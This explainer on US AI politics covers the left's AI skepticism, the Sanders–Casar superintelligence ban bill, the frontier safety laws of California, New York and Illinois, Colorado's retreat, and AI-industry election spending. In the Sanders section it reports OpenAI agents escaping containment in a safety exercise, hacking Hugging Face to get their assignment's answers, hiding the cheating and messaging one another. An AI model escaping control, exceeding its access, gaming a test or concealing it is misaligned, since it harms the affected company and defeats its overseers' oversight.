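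Progressives can fear AI without expecting it to become more capable. A company can use today's software to replace its illustrators or watch its warehouse workers more closely. But the two camps share at least one fear, that AI will give too much power to the people who control it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the safety side, lists takeover by those people as a risk, alongside takeover by AI itself. Sanders would call them oligarchs. He thinks they already have too much power, though, while the danger in the paper depends on technology that does not yet exist.

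### The "stochastic parrots" tradition

The left's doubts draw heavily on a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They called large language models "stochastic parrots" because the models produce likely sequences of words without knowing what the words refer to. Much of the paper was about practical harms, such as the energy used in training and the prejudices models absorb from internet text. Gebru lost her job at Google after a dispute over the paper (Google said she had resigned), and many critics of the industry concluded that companies could not be trusted to study their own products.

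Bender has also made the stronger claim that training on the form of language alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning." This is a claim about what meaning is, so no improvement in the models could refute it. For the same reason, it is a poor guide to what they can do. Chess programs, for example, beat every grandmaster without understanding what a king is.

Left-wing writers often treated it as a claim about ability anyway. Dan Kagan-Kans collected examples in *The left is missing out on AI*, a February 2026 essay in the AI newsletter *Transformer*. The novelist Cory Doctorow called AI a "spicy autocomplete machine," and a writer in *The Nation* compared its knowledge to a calculator's. Bender and Alex Hanna went further in their 2025 book *The AI Con*, calling artificial intelligence a bill of goods sold "to line someone's pockets."

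The quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's letter asking for a six-month pause cited the paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" in support. The researchers who wrote it objected within days. They blamed the people and companies deploying AI for harms such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power, and they wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data. Safety advocates generally accepted that these harms were real but thought losing control of AI would be far worse, and perhaps permanent.

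Attention to one concern does not seem to have crowded out the other in policy. Biden's 2023 executive order covered both, and Newsom signed a frontier safety law and a chatbot law within two weeks of each other. Crowding out is more plausible in funding and research careers, where the two communities compete.

A second accusation is that warnings of extinction are advertising, because they imply that the product is very powerful. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a program on AI's future at the University of Cambridge, told Kagan-Kans that newcomers hear chief executives say their technology might destroy the world, see them build it anyway, and conclude that the executives are either psychopaths or insincere. Some companies have used superintelligence as a selling point. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI Superintelligence* noted that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive,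 wants to make superintelligence safe by distributing it widely.

But the accusation doesn't fit Bostrom well, since he was writing in 1997 and had nothing to sell, or the employees who later endorsed a bill that could send their own bosses to prison. The accusation is also about motives, and although a company may exaggerate a danger to impress investors, the danger may still be real.

### How much of the hype argument survives

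Kagan-Kans argued that the left had given up on a subject it ought to care about, and he compared its magazines to conservatives who used to dismiss climate change. Part of his explanation was that researchers who expected rapid progress tended to leave universities for companies, which had the computers they needed, so people who listen only to academics hear mostly from skeptics. He thought politicians such as Sanders and Bores took AI more seriously than left-wing intellectuals did.

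The left's replies to the essay varied. *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate* rejected the essay's charge and described Transformer as an "effective altruist" newsletter, a reference to the philanthropic movement that funded much early AI safety work. A self-described "hard leftist and gadget lover" at Aftermath objected to the idea that being for or against technology follows political lines. But the progressive writer Catherine Bracy conceded in *The Critics are Right* that the left risked losing the political battle and needed to "get our story straight." *The left need sharper AI politics*, a New York Times column by an outsider to the left, was harsher and called the left's views on AI "irritable mental gestures in search of a consistent theme."

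Some on the left accept that AI is powerful and draw left-wing conclusions from that. In AlgorithmWatch's *Why left-wing parties are not pushing for GenAI*, the political scientist Alex Williams says that automation on the left's terms would require putting the technology under public control. The article points out that European states ran radio and television for decades, so public control would hardly be unusual. A historian commenting on Kagan-Kans's essay wrote that humanities scholars mostly accept that chatbots work but worry that students use them before learning to do the work themselves.

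Evidence since then has weakened the claim that AI cannot do much. In fall 2025 the magazine *n+1* predicted that the technology's improvement, "already slowing," would stall. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the speedup to the use of AI in research and development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). So a mild form of what safety researchers predicted has begun. Whether it can accelerate enough to produce superintelligence is still an open question, according to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*

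Other parts of the skeptics' case don't depend on AI being useless. Investors can overpay for a technology that works, as they did for railways, and Kagan-Kans himself thinks a crash is possible. He finds it contradictory that Doctorow expects bosses to replace workers with AI that can't do their jobs, but the two beliefs are compatible, because employers can adopt software that does a job badly, just as they can hire a person who does. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment has raised the related possibility of "AI washing," in which companies blame AI for layoffs they wanted for other reasons. If that explains most of the layoffs so far, workers have a grievance against their employers but little evidence of what AI will do to their jobs later.

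### Sun on populism and the neglect of jobs

Jasmine Sun's account of AI populism suggests that the argument over how capable AI is matters less to voters than to writers. The populists she describes in jasmi.news think AI's purposes are layoffs and surveillance, which could be true however capable the models are. She also expects established groups to use AI to argue for what they already wanted, much as politicians once justified their plans by pointing to China. Her example on the left is Sanders, who treats AI as a new reason for single-payer health care.

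Sun blames safety advocates for part of their isolation. For years, she wrote, they concentrated on existential risk and neglected everyday concerns such as jobs and mental health. When she told some of them in early 2025 that she was interested in AI's effect on work, one replied, "I don't worry much about short-term harms." Her evidence is mostly conversations like this one, and she grants that some groups have since changed their message and looked for unfamiliar allies. Still, her criticism of their emphasis is fair, because the standard safety demands of the time, such as testing models for help with weapons, did nothing for people about to lose their jobs.

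The two outlooks can also merge in ways neither camp wants. Days before Sun wrote, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The attacker had joined an online group that favors pausing AI and had written about existential risk, but he had also written that AI executives "are almost nothing like you," which is closer to populism. Sun did not claim to know the attacker's motive, and most safety advocates condemned the attack.

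She thinks the conflict will end peacefully only with a "grand bargain" that addresses the public's main fears and redistributes the gains from AI. She says she does not know what the bargain would contain.

### Sanders's route to a ban

Sanders's first concerns about AI were work and wealth, and he has never dropped them. In late 2025 he became the first member of Congress to back a moratorium on data centers. Axios reported that most Democrats asked about it at the time rejected the idea. Sanders has never dismissed AI as hype. In a Senate speech on February 25 (Congressional Record, 2026), he said the country was at the start of "the most profound technological revolution in world history."

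The moratorium bill a month later already reflected his fear of losing control. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) opens its findings with Elon Musk's prediction that AI and robots "will replace all jobs" and his older remark that building AI is like "summoning the demon." A draft published by Sen. Bernie Sanders' office (2026) also cited a call by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. In June, Sanders returned to the distribution of wealth. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year, according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026).

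In July, over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that they also tried to hide their cheating. Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own models that summer. In August, Sanders called on AI executives to stop building machines that humans cannot control, and on September 3 he and Casar announced legislation to ban superintelligence. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, quoted messages the OpenAI agents had sent one another, including "We should obey collective," and noted that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

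These incidents are good evidence that companies can lose control of their current models, but weaker evidence about superintelligence, because the agents were trying to complete a task people had given them. Sanders added the new fear to the old ones without changing whom he blamed. The same announcement promised to stop "AI oligarchs" from building uncontrollable machines.

Sanders has also argued, as many in the safety movement do, that the US should seek an agreement with China to limit AI. When he announced the moratorium bill in March, his office pointed out that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had both said they would favor slowing down if others did too. In September, while President Xi Jinping was visiting Washington, Sanders urged Trump to agree with Xi on limits, including a ban on superintelligence. Khanna asked for an agreement with China on inspections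 and safety standards, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Safety researchers have worked out in more detail what such a deal would need. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the scale of AI training. Because the two governments do not trust each other, inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners use them. Sanders would pause development at home without waiting for an international agreement. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a domestic pause without one. If China kept going, the pause might only change who builds superintelligence first.

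### What the superintelligence ban would do

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493 in the Senate, on September 23. It has three main prohibitions:

- Nobody could develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, which the sponsors define as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance "across most domains" or has the capability to destroy or disempower humanity, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.
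- Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic," meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and one is enough. They include the capacity to automate AI research, to help design nuclear or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions.
- Companies would have to pause development of "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with 10^25 or more arithmetic operations.

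The last figure is low by current standards. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably exceeded it, and an earlier Senate bill summarized by CongressDocket set its threshold for advanced AI ten times higher. Under the new bill, the pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). That could take years, and a president who disliked the department could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty.

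After the pause, companies would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it. The department would monitor frontier models and oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty," which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as forced dissolution and a permanent end to doing business.

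Criminal penalties make the bill's definitions matter a great deal, and the sponsors have already narrowed one of them to cover only systems that outperform people. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, so a system that only equaled people could have qualified. On the day they published it, OpenAI released a model called Astra, which OpenAI president Greg Brockman said might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026).

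The sponsors' definition refers only to human performance, without specifying whose, while Bostrom's refers to the best human brains and Sanders has described superintelligence as "smarter than any human." *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, gives another reason for doubt. If intelligence is not a single quantity, a very capable system can still fail at obvious tasks, and excellence on one kind of test doesn't establish broad ability. Whether a model exceeds people in "most domains" would then depend on how an official divides up the domains.

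The precursor rule has the opposite problem, since it may be clear enough to cover products already in use. Del Schlangen of Reason, a libertarian magazine, points out that the sponsors have said today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI," which is the first trait on the list. The bill punishes reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Casar says the bill targets recursive self-improvement, but the text uses the term once and doesn't define it.

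Schlangen's magazine opposes most regulation, but this objection is hard to answer. Defenders could reply that the department would write detailed rules, as agencies usually do, and that waiting for a precise definition of superintelligence could mean waiting until someone had built it. That is a decent argument for a pause based on training size, which companies can measure in advance, but a weaker one for a rule that could send engineers to prison. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs, but a model useful for medical research might well have one of the listed traits.

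Safety advocates were divided over the bill. Employees at leading AI companies endorsed it, including an OpenAI safety researcher who said "we shouldn't be playing such games," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but wanted "a more measured approach." Sanders answered the charge of alarmism by telling reporters it would be worse to be "asleep at the wheel," Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported.

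In November, after the election, Casar proposed a smaller "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thought might attract some Republicans. It would still need the definition that the larger bill lacks. A bipartisan proposal described by Rep. Whitesides' office, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have the government track self-improvement without banning it. That might be a sensible first step, because officials can't enforce a limit on self-improvement until they know how to measure it.

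### Where the remedies overlap

Progressives and the AI safety movement can support the same law for different reasons, and they can agree most easily on reporting rules. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would make top AI companies report incidents and let the government order them to shut a model down. A progressive who doubts that superintelligence is possible can still want to know when a company's software breaks into other people's computers.

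Sanders's own proposals show how hard it is to combine taxes with a halt. He estimated that his wealth fund would be worth $7 trillion, but his ban on the most powerful future models would probably shrink it, because AI companies' stock prices partly reflect what investors expect from future models.

| Remedy | Safety advocates' reason | Progressives' reason | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rules | Early warning of dangerous capabilities or loss of control | Public scrutiny of powerful companies | Broad, though progressives also want reports on harm to workers and children |
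| Liability | Gives developers a reason to prevent disasters | Compensates people harmed by existing products | Considerable on the principle, less on which harms come first |
| Taxes on AI companies | Little direct effect on safety | Pay for jobs programs or share the wealth | Compatible, but mainly a progressive priority |
| Data center moratorium | Could slow the growth of computing power, or move it abroad | Protects local communities and gives the public leverage over the industry | Partial, and both camps have internal disputes |
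| Development pause | Buys time to learn how to control advanced AI | Stops billionaires from imposing a dangerous technology | Sanders and some safety advocates agree, but others want narrower rules, and skeptics of AI's power see less need for it |

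## What have Democratic governors and legislatures done about AI safety laws?

Democratic states have mostly enacted reporting rules, which both progressives and safety advocates can support. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws covering frontier AI developers. Colorado passed a law on algorithmic discrimination and replaced it before it took effect. Democrats held the governor's office and both legislative chambers in all four states, so the disputes that decided what became law were mostly among Democrats.

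### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener's first frontier bill, SB 1047, applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and at least $100 million to train, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Developers would have had to test whether a model could cause critical harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and take reasonable precautions if it could. They would also have had to send their safety plans to the attorney general and be able to shut down any model they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). If a model caused catastrophic harm, the attorney general could have sued for up to 10% of what the developer spent on computing power to train it, or 30% for a repeat violation.

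Three organizations sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality. Teri Olle, the last group's director, said it was "long past due that we hold Big Tech accountable," according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from the office of Senator Scott Wiener. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed labor organizations as supporters. Safety advocates, unions and accountability groups were therefore already working together in Sacramento in 2024.

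Roll Call (2024) reported that Google and Mozilla opposed SB 1047. California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) said no amount of adjustment could fix the bill and asked for a national approach. The Chamber of Progress signed a coalition letter, R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), which objected that the bill regulated how companies develop models.

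Some of the campaign against the bill was misleading. The startup accelerator Y Combinator spread the claim that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse of their software. Brookings pointed out that perjury in California requires knowingly making a false statement. Wiener removed the perjury provision anyway, dropped a planned new agency, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic had suggested changes of this kind, according to Industry Insider, and so helped weaken this first bill, though it later supported state safety laws.

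### The House Democrats' objections

In August 2024, before the legislature had finished voting, eight Democrats in California's House delegation signed a letter asking Newsom to veto the bill. Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, who both represented parts of Silicon Valley, did most of the arguing, and Ro Khanna also signed. Nancy Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed." London Breed, San Francisco's mayor and a longtime ally of Wiener, said it needed more work, KQED reported. Khanna was a prominent progressive, so the split did not follow the party's usual divide between left and center.

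Lofgren mainly objected that the science was not ready. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she wrote that no standardized tests yet existed to establish whether a model might cause critical harm, and that the bill based liability on guidance nobody had written. In a second letter, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), both Silicon Valley Democrats, used the academic left's doubts about AI to argue against the bill. They cited congressional testimony by Emily Bender, who co-wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper, as contradicting many of the bill's assumptions.

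Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, answered that the largest developers had already promised the White House and governments meeting in Seoul to do this kind of testing. The federal standards institute had also published detailed draft guidance. He wrote that legislators would never legislate if they waited until standards were completely clear. This is a good reply to the claim that companies could not test their models, but it is less persuasive on liability, because a court would still have had to decide whether a company's tests were good enough, with little to compare them to.

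Lofgren also thought the bill focused on "hypothetical existential risks" and neglected misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes and job loss. Wiener replied that the bill was about weapons and cyberattacks, whatever one's view of the risk of human extinction, and that the California legislature usually passes a separate bill for each problem. He listed nine other AI bills under consideration that year, most of them about the harms she had named. He added that some of the companies fighting SB 1047 also opposed those bills.

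Her worry about open-source models, which developers publish for anyone to modify, was harder to answer. She argued that developers would stop publishing these models if they were liable for what strangers did with them. Wiener pointed out that the shutdown rule applied only to models still in the developer's possession. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Encode Justice's reply to the House Democrats, Gandhi added that responsibility would pass to anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model. But people can usually strip out a model's safeguards for far less than that, and the original developer would then have remained responsible.

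The two sides also disagreed about whether companies would leave California. Lofgren noted that Meta had withheld an advanced model from Europe because of European rules. Wiener said that companies that moved would still be covered by the bill if they did business in California, and that people had made the same prediction about the state's privacy law. His reply does not quite address the Meta example, since Meta kept its product out of the market, but few AI companies would want to give up customers in the world's fifth-largest economy.

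Finally, Lofgren and Eshoo thought Congress should handle AI safety, since it has to consider competition with China and any international agreement. Gandhi replied that they should write a federal law, since Congress could always override California's. Congress has still passed little on AI safety, so the sponsors' argument on this point now looks stronger.

Democratic legislators were much less divided over SB 1047 than the quarrel with Congress suggested. The Assembly passed the bill on August 28 by 48 votes to 16, with 46 Democrats and 2 Republicans in favor and 7 Democrats and 9 Republicans against, according to the roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024). More than a dozen members did not vote, which has the same effect as voting no because a bill needs a majority of the whole chamber. The Senate then approved the Assembly's changes by about three to one.

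Newsom vetoed the bill a month later. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a law covering only the largest models could create "a false sense of security," because smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

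### SB 53, the narrower law

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to recommend a framework, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out their recommendations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the bill "very light-touch." It applies to developers of models that take more than 10^26 operations to train, and the heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The law does not set a standard the plan has to meet. The companies must also summarize their risk assessments when they release a model and regularly send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally.

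The committee also listed what had been removed from the bill "to address opposition concerns." Wiener gave up independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and protection for contractors who report dangers. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, or 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company subject to the full duties.

Another change narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Loss of control of a model now counts only if it kills or injures someone. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so their escape would probably not have qualified. The law separately covers models that deceive their developers to get around monitoring, but it exempts evaluations designed to elicit that behavior, and OpenAI could argue that its safety exercise was one.

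Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53. Labor groups and Anthropic supported it. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it, while the state Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups said they would oppose it unless Wiener amended it further. The Senate had passed an early version 37–0, before Wiener added the disclosure rules. According to the California State Senate, the final version passed that chamber 29–8. Democrats held 30 of its 40 seats.

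SB 53 does not fit Newsom's stated reasons for his veto very well. Like the bill he vetoed, it covers only the largest models and takes no account of where people use them. But it omits that bill's duty to take reasonable precautions and its liability for catastrophic harm, which suggests that these mattered more to him than the size of the models.

SB 53 comes much closer than SB 1047 to what Lofgren and Eshoo had asked for. In August 2024 they said they could support SB 1047's whistleblower protections, its plan for a public computing cluster and its public reporting requirements, and SB 53 consists largely of those three things.

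California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The state's first annual summary of incident reports is due on January 1, 2027, and should give some idea of how much companies have reported.

### New York's RAISE Act

Alex Bores's RAISE Act passed both chambers of New York's legislature by wide margins in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes to it over the next six months. She complained that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity," in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it on December 19, a week after Trump's order against state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

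New York governors often sign a bill on the condition that legislators will amend it in their next session. The text Hochul signed in December was therefore the one the legislature had passed, and National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) described the promised amendments as the version that would govern companies. The legislature passed the amendments on March 11, 2026, and Hochul signed them on March 27, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

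| | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Those whose models cost over $100 million in computing power to train | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Dangerous models | Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban, but developers must publish safety plans | No ban, but developers must publish safety plans |
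| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general |

Both versions use the threshold of 10^26 operations, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The revenue test is identical to California's, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the closer match may make compliance easier for companies operating in both states. The most important provision removed was the ban on releasing dangerous models, because no other provision could have stopped a release.

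The amended law is stronger than the original in one respect, because the financial regulator's new office can write rules. This lets New York add requirements without another vote in the legislature. How much this strengthens the law will depend on the office's staff and on who is governor.

In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributes the changes to a conflict between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' desire for stronger rules. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the law after Hochul signed it but still asked for a federal one. The New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

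### Illinois and the return of audits

On July 6, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315. It requires large frontier developers in Illinois to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California had given up such a requirement, and no other state has one. In most other respects, the law closely resembles those of California and New York, as DLA Piper noted in *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

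The law uses the same $500 million revenue test. Latham & Watkins reports penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits do not start until 2028.

WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* cites safety experts who said the law would be the country's leading check on the major AI companies. They are probably right, though as much because other laws are weak as because this one is strong. An auditor can establish whether a company is following its safety plan and reporting incidents, but if the plan is weak, a clean audit does not show that the company's models are safe.

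The bill passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, MeriTalk reported. Democrats hold 40 seats in the Illinois Senate, so at least 12 Republicans must have voted for it. Pritzker said Congress and Trump "ought to be passing similar legislation," according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026).

Lawyers disagree about the combined effect of the three laws. Levi and colleagues call state AI laws an emerging patchwork, which is also the industry's usual complaint. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) says the three states have essentially created a national framework. The second description is more accurate for frontier developers, because a company that met the strictest version of each requirement could use largely the same safety plan in all three states.

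### Colorado's retreat

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was a technology accountability law with no rules specifically for frontier models. It covered "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. The act required companies that built or used these systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to assess the systems' effects in advance. Violations counted as deceptive trade practices, with penalties of up to $20,000 each. Governor Jared Polis signed the act but asked legislators to revise it, and they later postponed it to June 2026.

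The argument over revisions lasted two years. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes negotiations between consumer advocates and people worried about costs to companies with employees or customers in the state. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act, and the Justice Department moved to join the suit. The Colorado attorney general's office then agreed not to enforce the act until after the court ruled on xAI's request for an injunction, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*.

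Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1, and Polis signed it on May 14. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reported that Democratic leaders in both chambers sponsored it. LawFuel gives the votes as 57–6 in the House and 34–1 in the Senate, which means most Republicans voted for it.

Colorado's new law has no threshold based on computing power or revenue. It applies when an automated tool "materially influences" a consequential decision about a consumer, and it requires companies to tell people that they use such tools. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the new law drops the earlier law's duty to prevent discrimination and its detailed impact assessments. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed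 and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

Colorado's leading Democrats also disagreed about whether states should regulate AI. Polis supported a Republican proposal in Congress for a 10-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Phil Weiser, the state's attorney general, was among 40 attorneys general who opposed it, according to EPIC, a privacy group.

### Why the bills got weaker

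The evidence for industry pressure is the most direct. The California committee's list of cuts is close to an admission of it, and Andrews gives a similar account of New York. But the industry did not always agree. Anthropic supported SB 53 while the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and Mozilla's interest in open-source models differed from Google's.

Illinois fits this explanation least well, since its legislature imposed audits on the same companies almost unanimously. Illinois may have had less to lose, because few frontier developers are based there. It also acted later, when the public was more worried about AI. Either reason would mean that the industry's influence depends on a state's circumstances, which is plausible, but four states are too few to test it properly.

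Governors' national ambitions explain less. Newsom and Pritzker are both possible presidential candidates, yet Newsom vetoed the strictest frontier bill and Pritzker signed the strictest one that became law. Hochul was running for re-election in New York and Polis could not seek another term, but both wanted weaker laws than their legislatures had passed. Ambition could have pushed a governor toward technology donors in 2024 and toward voters worried about AI in 2026, so it is little help in predicting what a governor will do next.

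Some of the disagreement about costs was real, most clearly over Colorado's original law, which placed duties on ordinary employers and lenders, while the frontier laws put their heaviest duties on a handful of very large companies. In California, a year before SB 53 became law, Lofgren and Eshoo named the parts of SB 1047 they could accept, which is decent evidence that their objections were sincere. But those parts were also among the cheapest for companies, so either sincere doubts or industry pressure would have produced much the same law.

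Any of these positions could change, as Khanna's did. Two years after asking Newsom to veto SB 1047, he called for federal certification of models, which goes well beyond anything in that bill. By then AI agents had broken into real companies, and Khanna was considering a run for president.

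## How do AI companies and their critics spend money on elections?

AI companies and safety groups fought over SB 1047 and the RAISE Act mostly by lobbying officeholders. Since August 2025, the companies' investors, executives and employees have also spent heavily on elections. Most of their money has gone through two networks, Leading the Future and Public First. Each has a central super PAC that raises money, an affiliate for each party, and a nonprofit.

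### Leading the Future

Leading the Future wants a single federal framework for AI that would override stricter state laws. Consultants Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto run the network. Moffatt co-founded Targeted Victory, a Republican firm, and Vlasto, who is also Fairshake's spokesman, once worked for Chuck Schumer, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. OpenAI says it is independent of the network, but OpenAI's global policy chief reportedly helped conceive the network, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026).

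Four people have supplied almost all of the main committee's money. In 2025, Greg Brockman, Anna Brockman, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million of the $50.3 million total, NOTUS reported. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave another $12.5 million in February 2026. The committee's filing with the Federal Election Commission shows that it had $51.1 million left on March 31. It had raised about $75 million by then, and that total had hardly changed by late November, according to *Leading the Future*, a tally of commission data that Molly White keeps in her newsletter, Citation Needed.

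The network has claimed much more, announcing in April that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Some of the difference is probably money held by the nonprofit, Build American AI, and some was only promised. In September, Greg Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected to the network's campaign against Alex Bores. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, distanced himself from it in October.

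Build American AI had about $50 million in cash at the end of August, when it began a campaign in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin to defend data centers, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). The main committee had given it only $5 million in 2025, so most of the cash probably came from donors the public cannot identify. According to Sludge's *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (2026), the nonprofit also announced another super PAC, Building the Future, to back state and federal candidates. Building the Future spent $2.5 million on a single Senate race in South Carolina, and Citation Needed's tally still listed no donations to it three weeks after the election.

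### Public First

Former members of Congress Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, founded Public First to oppose Leading the Future. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, said in June that it had raised over $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic has given $40 million in total, but it made the second of its two $20 million gifts in July, after that announcement.

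Anthropic (2026) says that neither of its gifts may be used to influence the election of any candidate, so news reports that describe the network's super PACs as funded by Anthropic are not quite right. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed the restriction in April, which raised the question of who was paying for the advertisements. The known donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million of his own money in May, and several of the company's researchers, who gave between $250,000 and $1 million each. But Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calculated in the spring that the nonprofit had passed at least $5.5 million to the super PACs from donors it did not name.

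The gap has since grown. In late October, Citation Needed's *Public First* counted $23.3 million in spending by the network's super PACs but only $12.9 million in contributions, which leaves over $10 million without a listed source. Anthropic's restriction also separates the company from the elections less than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for the nonprofit's policy work, the nonprofit can spend more of other donors' money on campaigns.

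| Group | Role | Money | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Main super PAC | $75.1 million raised | Late November 2026 |
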